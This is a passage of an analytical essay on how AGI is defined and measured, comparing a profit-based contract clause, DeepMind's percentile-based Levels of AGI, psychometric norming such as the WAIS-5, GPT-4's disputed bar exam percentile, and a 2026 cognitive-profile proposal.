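An evaluator would have to count every attempt, including the failures. Even then, the result would depend on the market, because thousands of equally skilled AIs selling similar products couldn't all multiply their money by ten.

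| Test | What it measures | Who produces the result | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit clause | Profit a system could generate | The company selling the system | Prices and competition |
| Nadella's | Growth of the economy | Everyone who uses AI, and everyone else | Slow adoption and other causes of growth |
| Suleyman's | Money made from a fixed stake | The AI, with limited human help | Luck and the narrowness of the task |

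### Labor economics or corporate finance?

The profit figure has almost nothing to do with labor economics. The reported clause mentions no tasks, workers or wages, and the cost of the machines matters only as a business expense. A system could reach $100 billion in profit by replacing workers, selling entertainment or inventing a drug that nobody had been able to make, and all of these would count equally under the clause.

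The agreement may also have contained the charter definition, but that wording was already in the 2019 contract. The profit threshold added protection for investors but did not define which work counts or how to weigh it.

The profit definition takes its concepts and method from corporate finance, which deals with how companies raise money and what they owe in return. Each investor's maximum return is their investment multiplied by an agreed cap, and the threshold is the sum of those maximum returns. Deciding whether a system could generate the profits would have meant forecasting revenue and costs, as investors do when they value a company. The terms covering the board's determination and Microsoft's limited right to refuse consent are ordinary contract drafting.

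The figure came from investors' capped returns. Its origin is unusually well documented for a definition of AGI, because the investor documents reportedly stated both the total and what it included. The later history is consistent with this origin, since the figure lost its basis when OpenAI replaced capped returns with ordinary shares, and nobody ever revised it because of new evidence about what AI or human workers could do. Without the full text, nobody can rule out that the agreement also cites an economic study.

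## How does Levels of AGI rank systems by percentiles of skilled adults?

Unlike the profit clause, Levels of AGI compares AI systems with people, one task at a time. The scheme, which Morris and colleagues revised in September 2025, specifies how well a system must do a task to reach each level, but not which tasks count or how many it must do that well.

### The six principles

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier ideas of AGI, including OpenAI's charter definition and the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by questioning them. They drew six principles from these ideas.

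Levels of AGI proposes that a definition of AGI should describe what a system can do, not how, so AGI needn't be conscious or think like a person. The definition should cover both performance and generality. The tasks should be cognitive (non-physical) and include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. A system should qualify once it has shown it can do the tasks, even if nobody deploys it. The tasks should resemble things people value in real life, for social or artistic as well as economic reasons, even if that makes them harder to score. The definition should also mark stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

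### The grid

Levels of AGI classifies systems by their level of performance and by whether they are narrow or general. Narrow systems do one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while general systems do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks |
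| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini, as of 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | The voice assistants Siri and Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, a writing checker; DALL-E 2, an image generator | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess); AlphaGo (Go) | None |
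| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures); Stockfish (chess) | None |

Morris and colleagues originally called Level 4 "Virtuoso", the name that appears in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* They replaced it with "Exceptional", a term from another Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), because they thought it described the level better.

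*Levels of AGI* compares systems with unskilled people at Level 1, skilled adults at Levels 2 to 4, and everyone at Level 5. Level 0 is for software that isn't AI, whatever its performance. Calculator software therefore stays at Level 0 however well it does arithmetic, although Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes pocket calculators as "superhuman but narrow". Rating software at Level 0 because it isn't AI seems to conflict with the principle of ignoring how a system works.

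Levels of AGI also includes abilities that no human has, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals, at the top of its grid. A system with such an ability has no skilled adults to be ranked against, so it counts as superhuman by definition.

The two columns, narrow and general, are also rather coarse. A system that could do all of a lawyer's paperwork and nothing else would presumably be narrow, like a chess program, although its range would be far wider. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this two-way split and propose five levels of generality instead.

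### Who are the skilled adults?

The scheme defines "skilled adults" separately for each task. Almost every adult counts as skilled at recognizing a friend's face, but only the few who know both languages count as skilled at translating Finnish into Japanese.

The Competent level, like the charter definition, therefore requires a system to compete with specialists in many fields, though the system only has to match the median specialist in each.

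It is less clear how much ability an adult needs to count as skilled. Someone who studied Finnish for a year can translate a menu but not a novel. If people like this count, the median falls and the system's percentile rises. "Levels of AGI" gives only one example, English writing.

### From ten tasks to one rating

A rating depends on the minimum performance that a system reaches over most tasks. For each level, an evaluator would calculate:

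share of tasks = tasks at or above the level's percentile ÷ all tasks

The system's rating is the highest level for which this share is large enough to count as "most".

Suppose a system scores at these percentiles of skilled adults on a benchmark's ten tasks: 99, 95, 92, 91, 90, 60, 55, 52, 30 and 10. It reaches the median on eight tasks and the 90th percentile on five, so its rating depends on what share of tasks counts as "most".

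| Meaning of "most" | Tasks required | Percentile reached on that many tasks | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least half | 5 | 90th | Expert |
| More than half | 6 | 60th | Competent |
| At least 80% | 8 | 52nd | Competent |
| At least 90% | 9 | 30th | Below Competent |

If "most" means more than half, the system is Competent and misses Expert by one task. If it means 90%, the system isn't Competent and is presumably Emerging.

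The list of tasks matters as much as the fraction. Suppose the system's best task is writing, and someone splits it into writing reports and writing letters. If the system is equally good at both, it now reaches the 90th percentile on six tasks out of eleven instead of five out of ten. That is more than half, so the system becomes an Expert AGI without improving at anything.

Some tasks may also matter more than others. Morris and colleagues call metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills, "key prerequisites" for generality. A system at only the 10th percentile in learning new skills might not count as general, however well it does on other tasks. Morris and colleagues ask whether some tasks should be compulsory but don't decide.

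### Why so much is left open

Morris and colleagues leave these questions open, partly because they think it is impossible to list everything a sufficiently general intelligence could do. They therefore want a "living benchmark", with a procedure for proposing and agreeing on new tasks. They also consider the work too complex for one group, and want other organizations and disciplines to take part.

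Levels of AGI does not set a required share of tasks, such as 90%, because it treats the right figure as an open research question. It suggests the figure will probably be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

This expectation is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The rule for ratings refers to "most" tasks, and according to a later passage, a system has a given level of generality if it passes "the majority" of the benchmark. The system in the example is Competent under a majority standard, but not if it has to pass a very high percentage of tasks.

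Another open question is whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI. Morris and colleagues think this may depend on the task. For example, they would prefer to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is closer to what the car would replace.

These are respectable reasons for not publishing a benchmark in the same paper. But without the missing pieces, two evaluators could follow every rule, use identical data, and still give a system different levels.

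### How good are the placements?

Morris and colleagues describe the placements of example systems in the grid as approximate and report no percentile data for any of them. They say that classifying systems unambiguously will require a standard benchmark.

Morris and colleagues estimate that DALL-E 2 is Expert because its images are better than most people could draw. But the Expert level requires the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and "most people" can mean just over half of a group with no particular skill at drawing.

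A system's percentile among all adults could be much higher than its percentile among skilled adults. Suppose 1,000 adults each draw a picture, and judges prefer DALL-E 2's picture to 930 of theirs, which puts it at the 93rd percentile of adults. If 100 of the adults are skilled illustrators, and they include all 70 people who beat DALL-E 2, then it beat only 30 skilled illustrators. It is therefore at the 30th percentile of skilled adults, below the Competent level. Morris and colleagues may have been right that DALL-E 2 could compete with good illustrators, but the reason they gave doesn't show it.

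"Levels of AGI" keeps DALL-E 2 out of the Exceptional level because it draws hands with the wrong number of fingers and produces illegible text. These are sensible criticisms of its pictures, but they don't establish its percentile rank among skilled adults.

Morris and colleagues add that DALL-E 2 may be only Competent in practice, because most users can't write prompts that produce its best results. As evidence, they cite user studies and a marketplace where skilled users sell prompts. They conclude that benchmarks should approximate performance in actual use. This advice is reasonable, but it is in tension with their principle that a system's potential is enough. DALL-E 2 is left with two possible levels, and they don't say which one is official.

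Game-playing programs are easier to place because people and machines play under the same rules and anyone can compare their results, whereas most cognitive work has no equivalent of a chess rating. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997 but lost one of the games. Exceptional is a fair description of that record, and today's Stockfish is clearly stronger than any human.

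### Ratings since 2023

The chatbot ratings are now out of date. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading models Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and tasks that require factual accuracy. Overall, they rated the models Emerging AGI, or level 1 of 5, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT is an emerging AGI according to Google Deepmind* reported. The 2025 revision kept this assessment and its 2023 date.

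Recent AI progress in mathematics shows how outdated the assessment is. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists among AI's recent achievements a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. This was one of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have placed a newer model in the grid, although it published a successor to the scheme in 2026. *From AGI to ASI* comes closest to an updated rating. It was written by Google DeepMind staff, including Legg and Allan Dafoe, who also helped write "Levels of AGI". The paper uses "AGI" to mean Competent AGI (Level 2) and describes current models as "already superhuman in many respects (but not yet general enough)", which implies that they are still below that level.

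But Genewein and colleagues omit the word "skilled" and describe Competent AGI as "median human-level" on most cognitive tasks. This lowers the standard almost to nothing on tasks that few people have learned, such as translating Finnish, which the median adult can't do at all. They may only have been abbreviating, since they cite the original scheme and say that detailed distinctions are beyond their scope.

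Genewein and colleagues also define superintelligence differently. A system that matched experts across a broad range of tasks would be an Expert AGI in the grid, but they consider it arguably a form of superintelligence. They reserve the term "artificial superintelligence" for systems that outperform large groups of experts, not just every individual. Their example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

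In September 2026, Legg told the Financial Times that it was premature to say AGI had been achieved (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). In its launch essay, the new DeepMind Institute, which Legg directs with two colleagues, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain and points out that current systems still fail at some basic tasks. A few such failures would rule out AGI under this definition but not under Levels of AGI, which requires success at only most tasks.

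Other organizations have rated recent models on different scales, sometimes using the same terms. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, calls GPT-6 Astra "competent AGI". Forrester's competent stage requires a system to work effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, and isn't defined by percentiles. *A Definition of AGI* scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, but these figures measure progress toward the abilities of a well-educated adult, not the percentage of people each model outperforms.

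AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) includes Levels of AGI among the frameworks for judging Astra, and notes that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. It reports that on ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar problems, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Astra scored 99.9%, the figure Brockman cited, with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, and 62.7% with the standard software. So the way people connect a model to a task still affects its rating, as it did with DALL-E 2's prompts.

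GDPval is the most relevant evidence about skilled adults. GPT-5.2 Pro beat a randomly chosen professional 60% of the time, which puts it on average at about the 60th percentile of those professionals. This makes it plausible that the model reached the median on most tasks in self-contained office work, though an average can't show that it did.

Current models are therefore probably Competent if the benchmark consists of such work and "most" means a majority. The case is much weaker if the benchmark includes long, messy projects and learning on the job, or if a system has to reach the median on 90% of the tasks.

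### Is the charter definition "Exceptional"?

Morris and colleagues match Competent AGI with earlier definitions, including those of Legg and the AI researcher Murray Shanahan. Legg's definition refers to cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Most adults have the skills for such tasks, so the median skilled adult is close to the median adult, and Competent fits well. Shanahan's refers to learning as broad a range of tasks as a human can, which also suggests a person of ordinary ability.

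Levels of AGI also places Suleyman's million-dollar test at Competent, but that level fits it less well. Few experienced retailers could multiply their money by ten within months, so a system that did so reliably would be well above the median at that task.

"Levels of AGI" puts OpenAI's charter definition at Exceptional and explains only that the definition sets a threshold of labor replacement. The charter's wording gives this placement limited support. A system at the 60th percentile of accountants outperforms most accountants, and many people would say it outperforms humans at accounting. Altman's later comparison with a median human coworker points to Competent.

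Replacing workers doesn't obviously require the 99th percentile, since a cheap system can replace people without outperforming them. In their discussion of risk, Morris and colleagues expect job displacement at the Expert level (90th percentile), as more industries reach the point of substituting machines for human labor. By that reasoning, a threshold for replacing labor belongs at the 90th percentile or below.

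A better argument for Exceptional would start from the charter's words "highly autonomous". Morris and colleagues have a separate scale for autonomy, which runs from no AI through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to a fully autonomous agent. They expect full autonomy to become practical at around the Exceptional level. But they don't use this to justify where they put the charter, and they stress that capability and autonomy are different. A developer could give a Competent system a lot of freedom or keep an Exceptional one under close control.

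### The driving-automation model

Morris and colleagues modeled their levels on a scale from SAE International, a standards organization. The scale grades driving automation from Level 0, where the car has none, to Level 5, where it can drive itself anywhere a person could. They credit it with allowing clear discussions of policy and progress, and hope their levels will do the same for AGI.

The SAE levels depend on how the car and the driver divide the work. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but the driver has to take over when asked. At Level 4, it needs no driver within set limits, such as a particular city.

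None of the SAE levels ranks a car against human drivers, so a Level 4 car could drive worse than the median motorist and a Level 2 car could steer excellently. The SAE scale therefore resembles the autonomy scale in "Levels of AGI" much more than the performance scale. Morris and colleagues also separate automation from performance when they estimate that a Level 5 self-driving car would rate as Exceptional or Superhuman narrow AI.

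Levels of AGI takes the idea of shared, numbered stages starting at zero from SAE. The SAE scale has no percentiles, and Morris and colleagues cite no source for using them or for choosing 50, 90 and 99. Placing a system at a percentile of skilled adults requires data about those adults, whereas an engineer can assign an SAE level by working out what the driver still has to do.

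## Are percentiles of skilled adults psychometric norms?

Psychologists find percentiles by testing people. The "skilled adults" in Levels of AGI sound like a norm group, but Morris and colleagues set the paper's percentiles without testing anyone. The norming of a real intelligence test shows how much work it takes to get from such a description to a usable score.

### Norming an intelligence test

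The Wechsler scales have been the most popular IQ tests in the world for more than fifty years. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) describes the norming of the current adult version, the WAIS-5.

The test covers people aged 16 to 90 in the United States. Between February 2023 and January 2024, the publisher tested 2,020 of them, with 180 in each age band up to 69 and 100 in each older band. The publisher stratified the sample, recruiting set numbers of people from different parts of the population. The mix of sexes, ethnic groups, education levels and regions closely matched the 2022 census.

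Everyone in the sample answered the same questions under the same instructions and time limits. Seven subtests make up the full-scale IQ. In one, people explain what words mean, and in another they copy symbols against the clock. An examiner adds up the points and uses the publisher's tables to convert the total into a rank within the person's age group. An eighty-year-old can therefore copy symbols much more slowly than a student and still get an average score.

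An IQ is a deviation score. It shows how far someone is from the group's average, measured in standard deviations, a unit that reflects how widely the group's scores are spread:

z = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

IQ = 100 + 15 × z

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, each IQ corresponds to a percentile:

percentile = 100 × Φ(z)

Here Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z. An IQ of 100 is at the 50th percentile, 115 at the 84th and 130 at the 98th.

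The publisher also reports how consistent the scores are. The full-scale IQ has an average reliability of 0.97, where 1 would mean no random error, and the scores of 201 people who took the test twice, about a month apart, had a correlation of 0.93. The reliability gives the typical error in one person's score:

standard error = 15 × √(1 − 0.97) ≈ 2.6 points

A score of 110 is at the 75th percentile, but its 95% margin of error runs from about 105 to 115, or from the 63rd percentile to the 84th. Even an excellent test can't give a very precise percentile for someone near the middle.

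Norms also go out of date. Americans' scores rose by about three points a decade for most of a century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. At that rate, the previous edition, normed in 2007 and 2008, now gives scores about five points too high. An error of this kind can affect whether someone is executed, because the Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disabilities in 2002 and courts use IQ as part of the evidence. Winter and colleagues found that the trend may be slowing. When 186 people took both editions, the difference was only 1.2 points per decade.

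### Levels of AGI, step by step

| Step | WAIS-5 | Levels of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Population | People in the United States aged 16 to 90 | Adults who have the skill, a different group for each task |
| Sample | 2,020 people, matched to the census | None |
| Items | 20 fixed subtests | None, only areas to cover, such as spatial reasoning and creativity |
| Conditions | The same for everyone | Undecided, including whether people may use AI |
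| Conversion | Tables that turn points into ranks | Cutoffs at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles, with no scores to apply them to |
| Reliability | 0.97 | None reported |

Morris and colleagues write that their percentiles refer to "a sample of adults who possess the relevant skill", so they seem to have had something like norming in mind. Someone with enough money and volunteers could fill most of the gaps in the table.

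The "living benchmark" poses a more basic difficulty, because norms hold only for the questions that the norm group answered. If testers keep adding tasks, they have to recruit and test skilled adults on each new one before they can convert scores on it to percentiles. They would also need to retest people on the old tasks, probably more often than the makers of the Wechsler scales do, because AI tools are changing how well skilled adults work.

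It is normal to compare someone with a narrower group than the whole population. The WAIS-5 does this by age, and its publisher, Pearson, also offers scores that take account of a person's background (*Score Report with Demographically Referenced Scores*, 2024). But an examiner can find out someone's age or years of schooling without looking at the test score. Finding out whether they have the relevant skill takes another test and a pass mark, and *Levels of AGI* provides neither.

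Norming is also a reasonable answer to Majumdar's point that people vary too much for "human" performance to have a fixed level. The WAIS-5 doesn't require people to be alike, because its norming sample captures how they differ. But a sample can't determine which tasks belong in the test.

Morris and colleagues allow that a benchmark might cover the categories in psychologists' theories of intelligence, but only if someone first checks that the tests are valid for computers. That warning applies here too. One Wechsler subtest, for example, asks people to repeat numbers in order. People who do this well also tend to reason well, which is why the subtest contributes to an IQ, but a computer can store a million digits without being able to reason at all. Even a perfectly normed human test could therefore give a meaningless result for a machine, and Morris and colleagues were probably right to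 prefer realistic tasks.

### How much the comparison group matters

Suppose a task has a scale on which all adults average 100, with a standard deviation of 15. Adults who have the skill average 120, with a standard deviation of 10, and specialists average 130, with a standard deviation of 8. Scores in all three groups are normally distributed. An AI system scores 120.

| Comparison group | Percentile of a score of 120 | Score needed for Competent | Score needed for Expert |
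|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 91st | 100 | 119 |
| Skilled adults | 50th | 120 | 133 |
| Specialists | 11th | 130 | 140 |

The same performance is rated Expert, Competent or below Competent, depending on the group the system is compared with. A system needs a score of 130 to be Competent among specialists, which is nearly the 133 it needs to be Expert among skilled adults. Two evaluators' ratings can easily differ by a whole level if one counts anyone who can do the task as "skilled" and the other counts only people who do it for a living.

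### GPT-4 and the bar exam

A dispute about GPT-4, an older model, illustrates this with real data. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for lawyers in many US states, with a score of 298 out of 400, in the top 10% of test-takers.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the basis of the ranking. The exam's makers don't publish percentiles, and OpenAI's technical report gave no source for GPT-4's. The figure roughly matched a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois, which put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates.

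Martínez then ranked the same score against other groups. Illinois had also published a chart for July. For first-time candidates there was no chart, so Martínez assumed a normal distribution, took the mean of 287.6 from official figures and worked out the standard deviation from New York's pass rate:

standard deviation = (pass mark − mean) ÷ z

Here z is the point on the bell curve that separates candidates who failed from those who passed. Martínez removed all scores below 270, the most common pass mark, to compare GPT-4 with qualified lawyers.

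| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The 45th percentile follows from the figures for first-time candidates. About 31% of them score below 270, so GPT-4 beat 62 − 31 = 31 of every 69 who passed, or 45%. (The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, but its results give the 45th.)

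Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as saying that people who pass are the right group if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with an actual lawyer. People who pass are also the closest match for "skilled adults". On the whole exam, GPT-4 would be just short of Expert by the February chart and just short of Competent among people who passed.

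The researchers who ran the simulated exam reject Martínez's lower ranking, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. The figures for first-time candidates and people who passed are estimates, and a different standard deviation would move them by a few points. But excluding everyone who failed must lower the rank of any passing score.

GPT-4's percentile also depended on the prompt. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice section and got almost the same accuracy as the original test, 75.6% against 75.7%. When Martínez changed only the instructions, GPT-4 got 70.9% right with a bare request to answer the question and 79.5% with a detailed prompt that included worked examples. Those scores are at the 48th and 82nd percentiles among people who passed. Human candidates all get the same instructions, but nobody has settled what the equivalent would be for a machine.

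The essay scores are less certain than the multiple-choice scores. The lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays were among the researchers running the test. They reported no official rubric and no training as bar examiners, and at first they knew whose work they were grading. This makes the essay percentiles doubtful for every comparison group.

GPT-4 passed the bar exam whether it ranked at the 90th percentile or the 45th, because passing doesn't depend on the comparison group. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reports that GPT-4's score of 297 beats even Arizona's high pass mark of 273. State examiners nearly always publish pass rates instead of percentiles, because lawyers need to pass to get a license, whatever their rank.

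### What percentiles leave out

Percentiles rank performances but don't show how far apart they are. By Martínez's estimates, a first-time candidate who improves from 280 to 290 on the bar exam rises from the 41st percentile to the 53rd, while one who improves from 360 to 370 rises only from the 98th to the 99th. The cutoffs in Levels of AGI handle this better than evenly spaced ones would. On a bell curve, the 90th percentile is about 1.3 standard deviations above the 50th, and the 99th is about 1.0 above the 90th, so the steps are similar in size. But a sample is needed to show whether real scores on a given task follow a bell curve.

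A percentile can also mislead readers about the quality of the work. Suppose skilled proofreaders catch 96% of errors on average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Many publishers would gladly use a system that catches 94%, but it is at about the 2nd percentile. Now suppose professional exchange-rate forecasters are right 51% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. A system that matches them is at the median and counts as Competent, although nobody should rely on its forecasts.

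The Superhuman level, which requires a system to outperform 100% of humans, has a different problem, because no sample can establish it. If a system beats everyone in a random sample of *n* people, the largest share of the population that could plausibly still beat it is about

3 ÷ n

at 95% confidence. With a sample as large as that of the WAIS-5, this is 0.15%, or about 400,000 American adults. Extending a bell curve beyond the sample doesn't help, because the curve never reaches zero and so always predicts that someone in a large enough population will score higher.

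Games are also easier to rate than other work because their best players are known. Chess tournaments have identified them, and a program only has to beat them, but nobody knows who the best tax adviser in the world is. Morris and colleagues use a similar argument to rate AlphaFold as Superhuman, since it predicts protein structures better than the world's top scientists.

Another problem is that the comparison group changes with each task. Everyone in the Wechsler sample took all seven subtests that make up the full-scale IQ, so the publisher knows how often the same person does well on several of them. The overall rank depends on how often this happens. If the subtests had a typical correlation of 0.5, someone at the 98th percentile on each of the seven would be at about the 99.6th overall, because few people do so well on all of them.

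Levels of AGI has no equivalent group of people who attempt every task. Suppose a benchmark has 30 everyday tasks that almost any adult can do and 70 that need training. A very versatile person who has trained for five of the 70 would count as skilled at 35 tasks. A system at the median of skilled adults on every task would match the typical skilled adult at all 100. Nobody could match this system across the benchmark, although the label "Competent" suggests an ordinary person and "50th percentile" suggests that half of people do better. If nearly all the tasks were everyday ones, Competent would be much closer to ordinary human ability.

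### Would a fixed standard be better?

In ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an article for teachers, the testing expert James Popham describes how the psychologist Robert Glaser found that percentiles had limited use in the classroom. During the Second World War, Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews by comparing them with earlier trainees, which worked well because the military wanted the best candidates for a limited number of places. In the 1950s he turned to programmed instruction, in which students have to master each small step before starting the next. Nearly all of them scored high, so ranking one near-perfect score above another was pointless.

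In a 1963 article, Glaser introduced criterion-referenced measurement as an alternative to norm-referenced ranking. It places the student on a scale from no proficiency to perfect performance, and each point corresponds to things the student can do. *Standards and Criteria* (Glass, 1976) quotes Glaser's explanation that such a measure is "independent of reference to the performance of others".

Popham gives the example of a spelling test based on a list of 250 hard words. A student who gets 90% right can probably spell about 90% of the list. The same student might be at the 30th, 78th or 98th percentile, depending on how well the norm group spells. Popham also stresses that the distinction applies to interpretations and not to tests, since anyone can read the same spelling test either way. For example, people dispute GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam but not that it passed.

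Glaser's problem with high scores also applies to the top level in Levels of AGI. A translation program that makes one mistake in a thousand words and another that makes one in a million might both beat every human translator. Percentiles would place both at Superhuman, while a standard based on errors would show the thousandfold difference in their error rates.

A fixed standard needs a cutoff, and Glaser was unclear whether his "criterion" included one. *Comments on criterion-referenced testing* (Livingston, 1980) notes that Glaser wrote both of describing behavior at every point on the scale and of setting minimum levels. According to Popham, most specialists had dropped the idea of a criterion as a minimum level by the end of the 1970s. People who want to know whether a system is AGI can't drop it, because they need a yes or a no.

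Glass thought such cutoffs were always arbitrary. He had met experts who required 70% or 90% correct without asking how hard the questions were. On one reading test, 88% of second-graders could pick out the word "girl" but only 56% could pick out "firm", although both questions tested the same spelling of the same sound. A rule of "eight out of ten" would be easier to meet with words like "girl" than with words like "firm". A rule that an AI must complete 80% of a set of legal tasks has the same flaw.

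Percentiles have the advantage that if the legal tasks are unusually hard, human lawyers will do worse on them too, so the system's rank may barely change. But percentiles still need cutoffs, and Morris and colleagues could as easily have chosen 60, 85 and 95.

For assessing risk, one of the purposes of Levels of AGI, a fixed standard is usually better than a percentile. If a model can break into a power company's network, it is dangerous whether it is at the 40th percentile of skilled hackers or the 95th. Morris and colleagues discuss Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which uses fixed standards by tying its safety levels to specific dangerous capabilities. They suggest that an AGI benchmark could include tests matched to those levels.

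A fixed standard can't show whether a system is as capable as people, because that requires measuring what people can do. But the two approaches can be combined. Evaluators could test a sample of qualified translators once and keep their median error rate as the standard. The standard would have a known relation to human ability but wouldn't change as translators started using better tools, much as a base year would keep falling prices from changing the charter's threshold.

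### Does "skilled adults" just mean competent workers?

*Levels of AGI* may have less to do with IQ than its percentiles suggest. "Skilled adults" could mean people who are competent at a job, which would make the scheme more like occupational standards, such as the requirements for a license.

The names of the levels support this reading. The glossary of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) describes achievement levels as ordered categories, often running from "novice" to "expert", and refers readers to its entry on cut scores. "Competent" and "Expert" belong to that vocabulary. Morris and colleagues' reason for keeping DALL-E 2 out of the Exceptional level also supports this reading, because drawing hands badly is a failure to meet a standard, not a rank among skilled adults.

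The choice of tasks also makes Levels of AGI less like an intelligence test. Glaser and Silver (1994), in *Assessment, Testing, and Instruction*, distinguish two traditions in educational measurement. Selection tests, which developed from Alfred Binet's work on intelligence in France, are meant to predict how well someone will learn. Assessments of outcomes measure what someone has learned to do. Writing an essay or a program belongs mainly to the second tradition. The main exception is the ability to learn new skills, which is close to what Binet wanted to measure.

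The numerical thresholds don't fit the occupational reading, because if the group consists of competent workers, half of them fall below its median and so don't qualify as Competent. A licensing exam doesn't require a fixed share of people to fall short. The most common pass mark on the bar exam is 270, but Martínez's estimates imply that the median score among those who pass is about 302. GPT-4 scored 298, which is enough for a license but slightly too low for Competent.

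The paper's only example of a skilled group, people fluent in English, isn't an occupation either. The occupational reading therefore fits the names of the levels and some of the reasoning about examples better than the rule for assigning a level. To apply that reading consistently, an evaluator would have to replace the percentiles with descriptions of what a competent worker in each field can do.

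### Did Levels of AGI borrow from psychometrics?

Morris and colleagues don't acknowledge psychometrics as a source, and mention it only when discussing what a future benchmark might contain. They evidently knew something about the field, but that doesn't show they took their percentile scheme from it.

The scheme takes more from psychometrics than the word "percentile". It ranks performance on mental tasks and specifies a reference group, both in roughly the psychometric sense. The main difference is that the reference group changes from task to task, so the scheme never ranks a system against people's overall performance the way an IQ test does.

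"Levels of AGI" doesn't use the psychometric method. Its 2023 scheme has no fixed questions, norm group, standard conditions, conversion tables or estimate of error, and Google DeepMind did not propose sampling people until 2026. Without a sample, a rating in the grid is an informed guess about where a system would rank. It resembles the two managers' rating of their translation software, although Morris and colleagues at least call their placements approximate.

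## Have later definitions adopted psychometric methods?

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind published in March, calls the 2023 levels a first step and proposes comparing AI systems with a large sample of adults who attempt the same tasks. Three of its 13 authors (Morris, Dafoe and Legg) also worked on the levels.

Unlike "Levels of AGI", the new paper credits psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science for its account of intelligence. These fields are broader than psychometrics and include brain imaging and laboratory experiments as well as tests. But the acknowledgement is unusual. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers had debated general intelligence "largely without reference" to the literature on testing it in humans.

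### Ten faculties and three profiles

Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. They expect that a system with a serious weakness in any faculty will fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

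Each task should isolate one ability. Evaluators would keep the questions private, or "held out", because a model trained on the answers could score well without having the ability. An independent organization would audit the tasks and the results. People and AI systems would get the same instructions, examples and tools, a point that "Levels of AGI" left open.

For each faculty, evaluators would then calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. These ten percentages make up the system's cognitive profile. Burnell and colleagues describe three hypothetical profiles.

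| Profile | What they would conclude |
|---|---|
| Below the median on at least one faculty | The system has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations |
| Above the median on all ten | It matches at least half of the sample and will probably do well in many real situations |
| At the 99th percentile on all ten | It matches almost anyone in the sample, but needs further scrutiny because no sample captures the full range of human ability |

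They don't say which of these profiles, if any, would count as AGI.

The second profile is harder to achieve than it sounds. If scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only one adult in eleven would be above the median on all ten. Similarly, a system exactly at the median on every faculty would beat half of the sample on each one but only one person in eleven on all ten, so "at least half of the sample" holds only for each faculty separately. Because the plan scores each person on every faculty, evaluators could calculate the actual proportion, which they couldn't do under "Levels of AGI".

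### Item response theory

To build a profile, evaluators need one score per faculty for each person and system. The simplest method is to combine the results of all the tasks. Burnell and colleagues suggest that item response theory might be more informative. This is a family of statistical models that psychometricians use to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between the two:

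chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance is 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and 27% if it is one unit lower.

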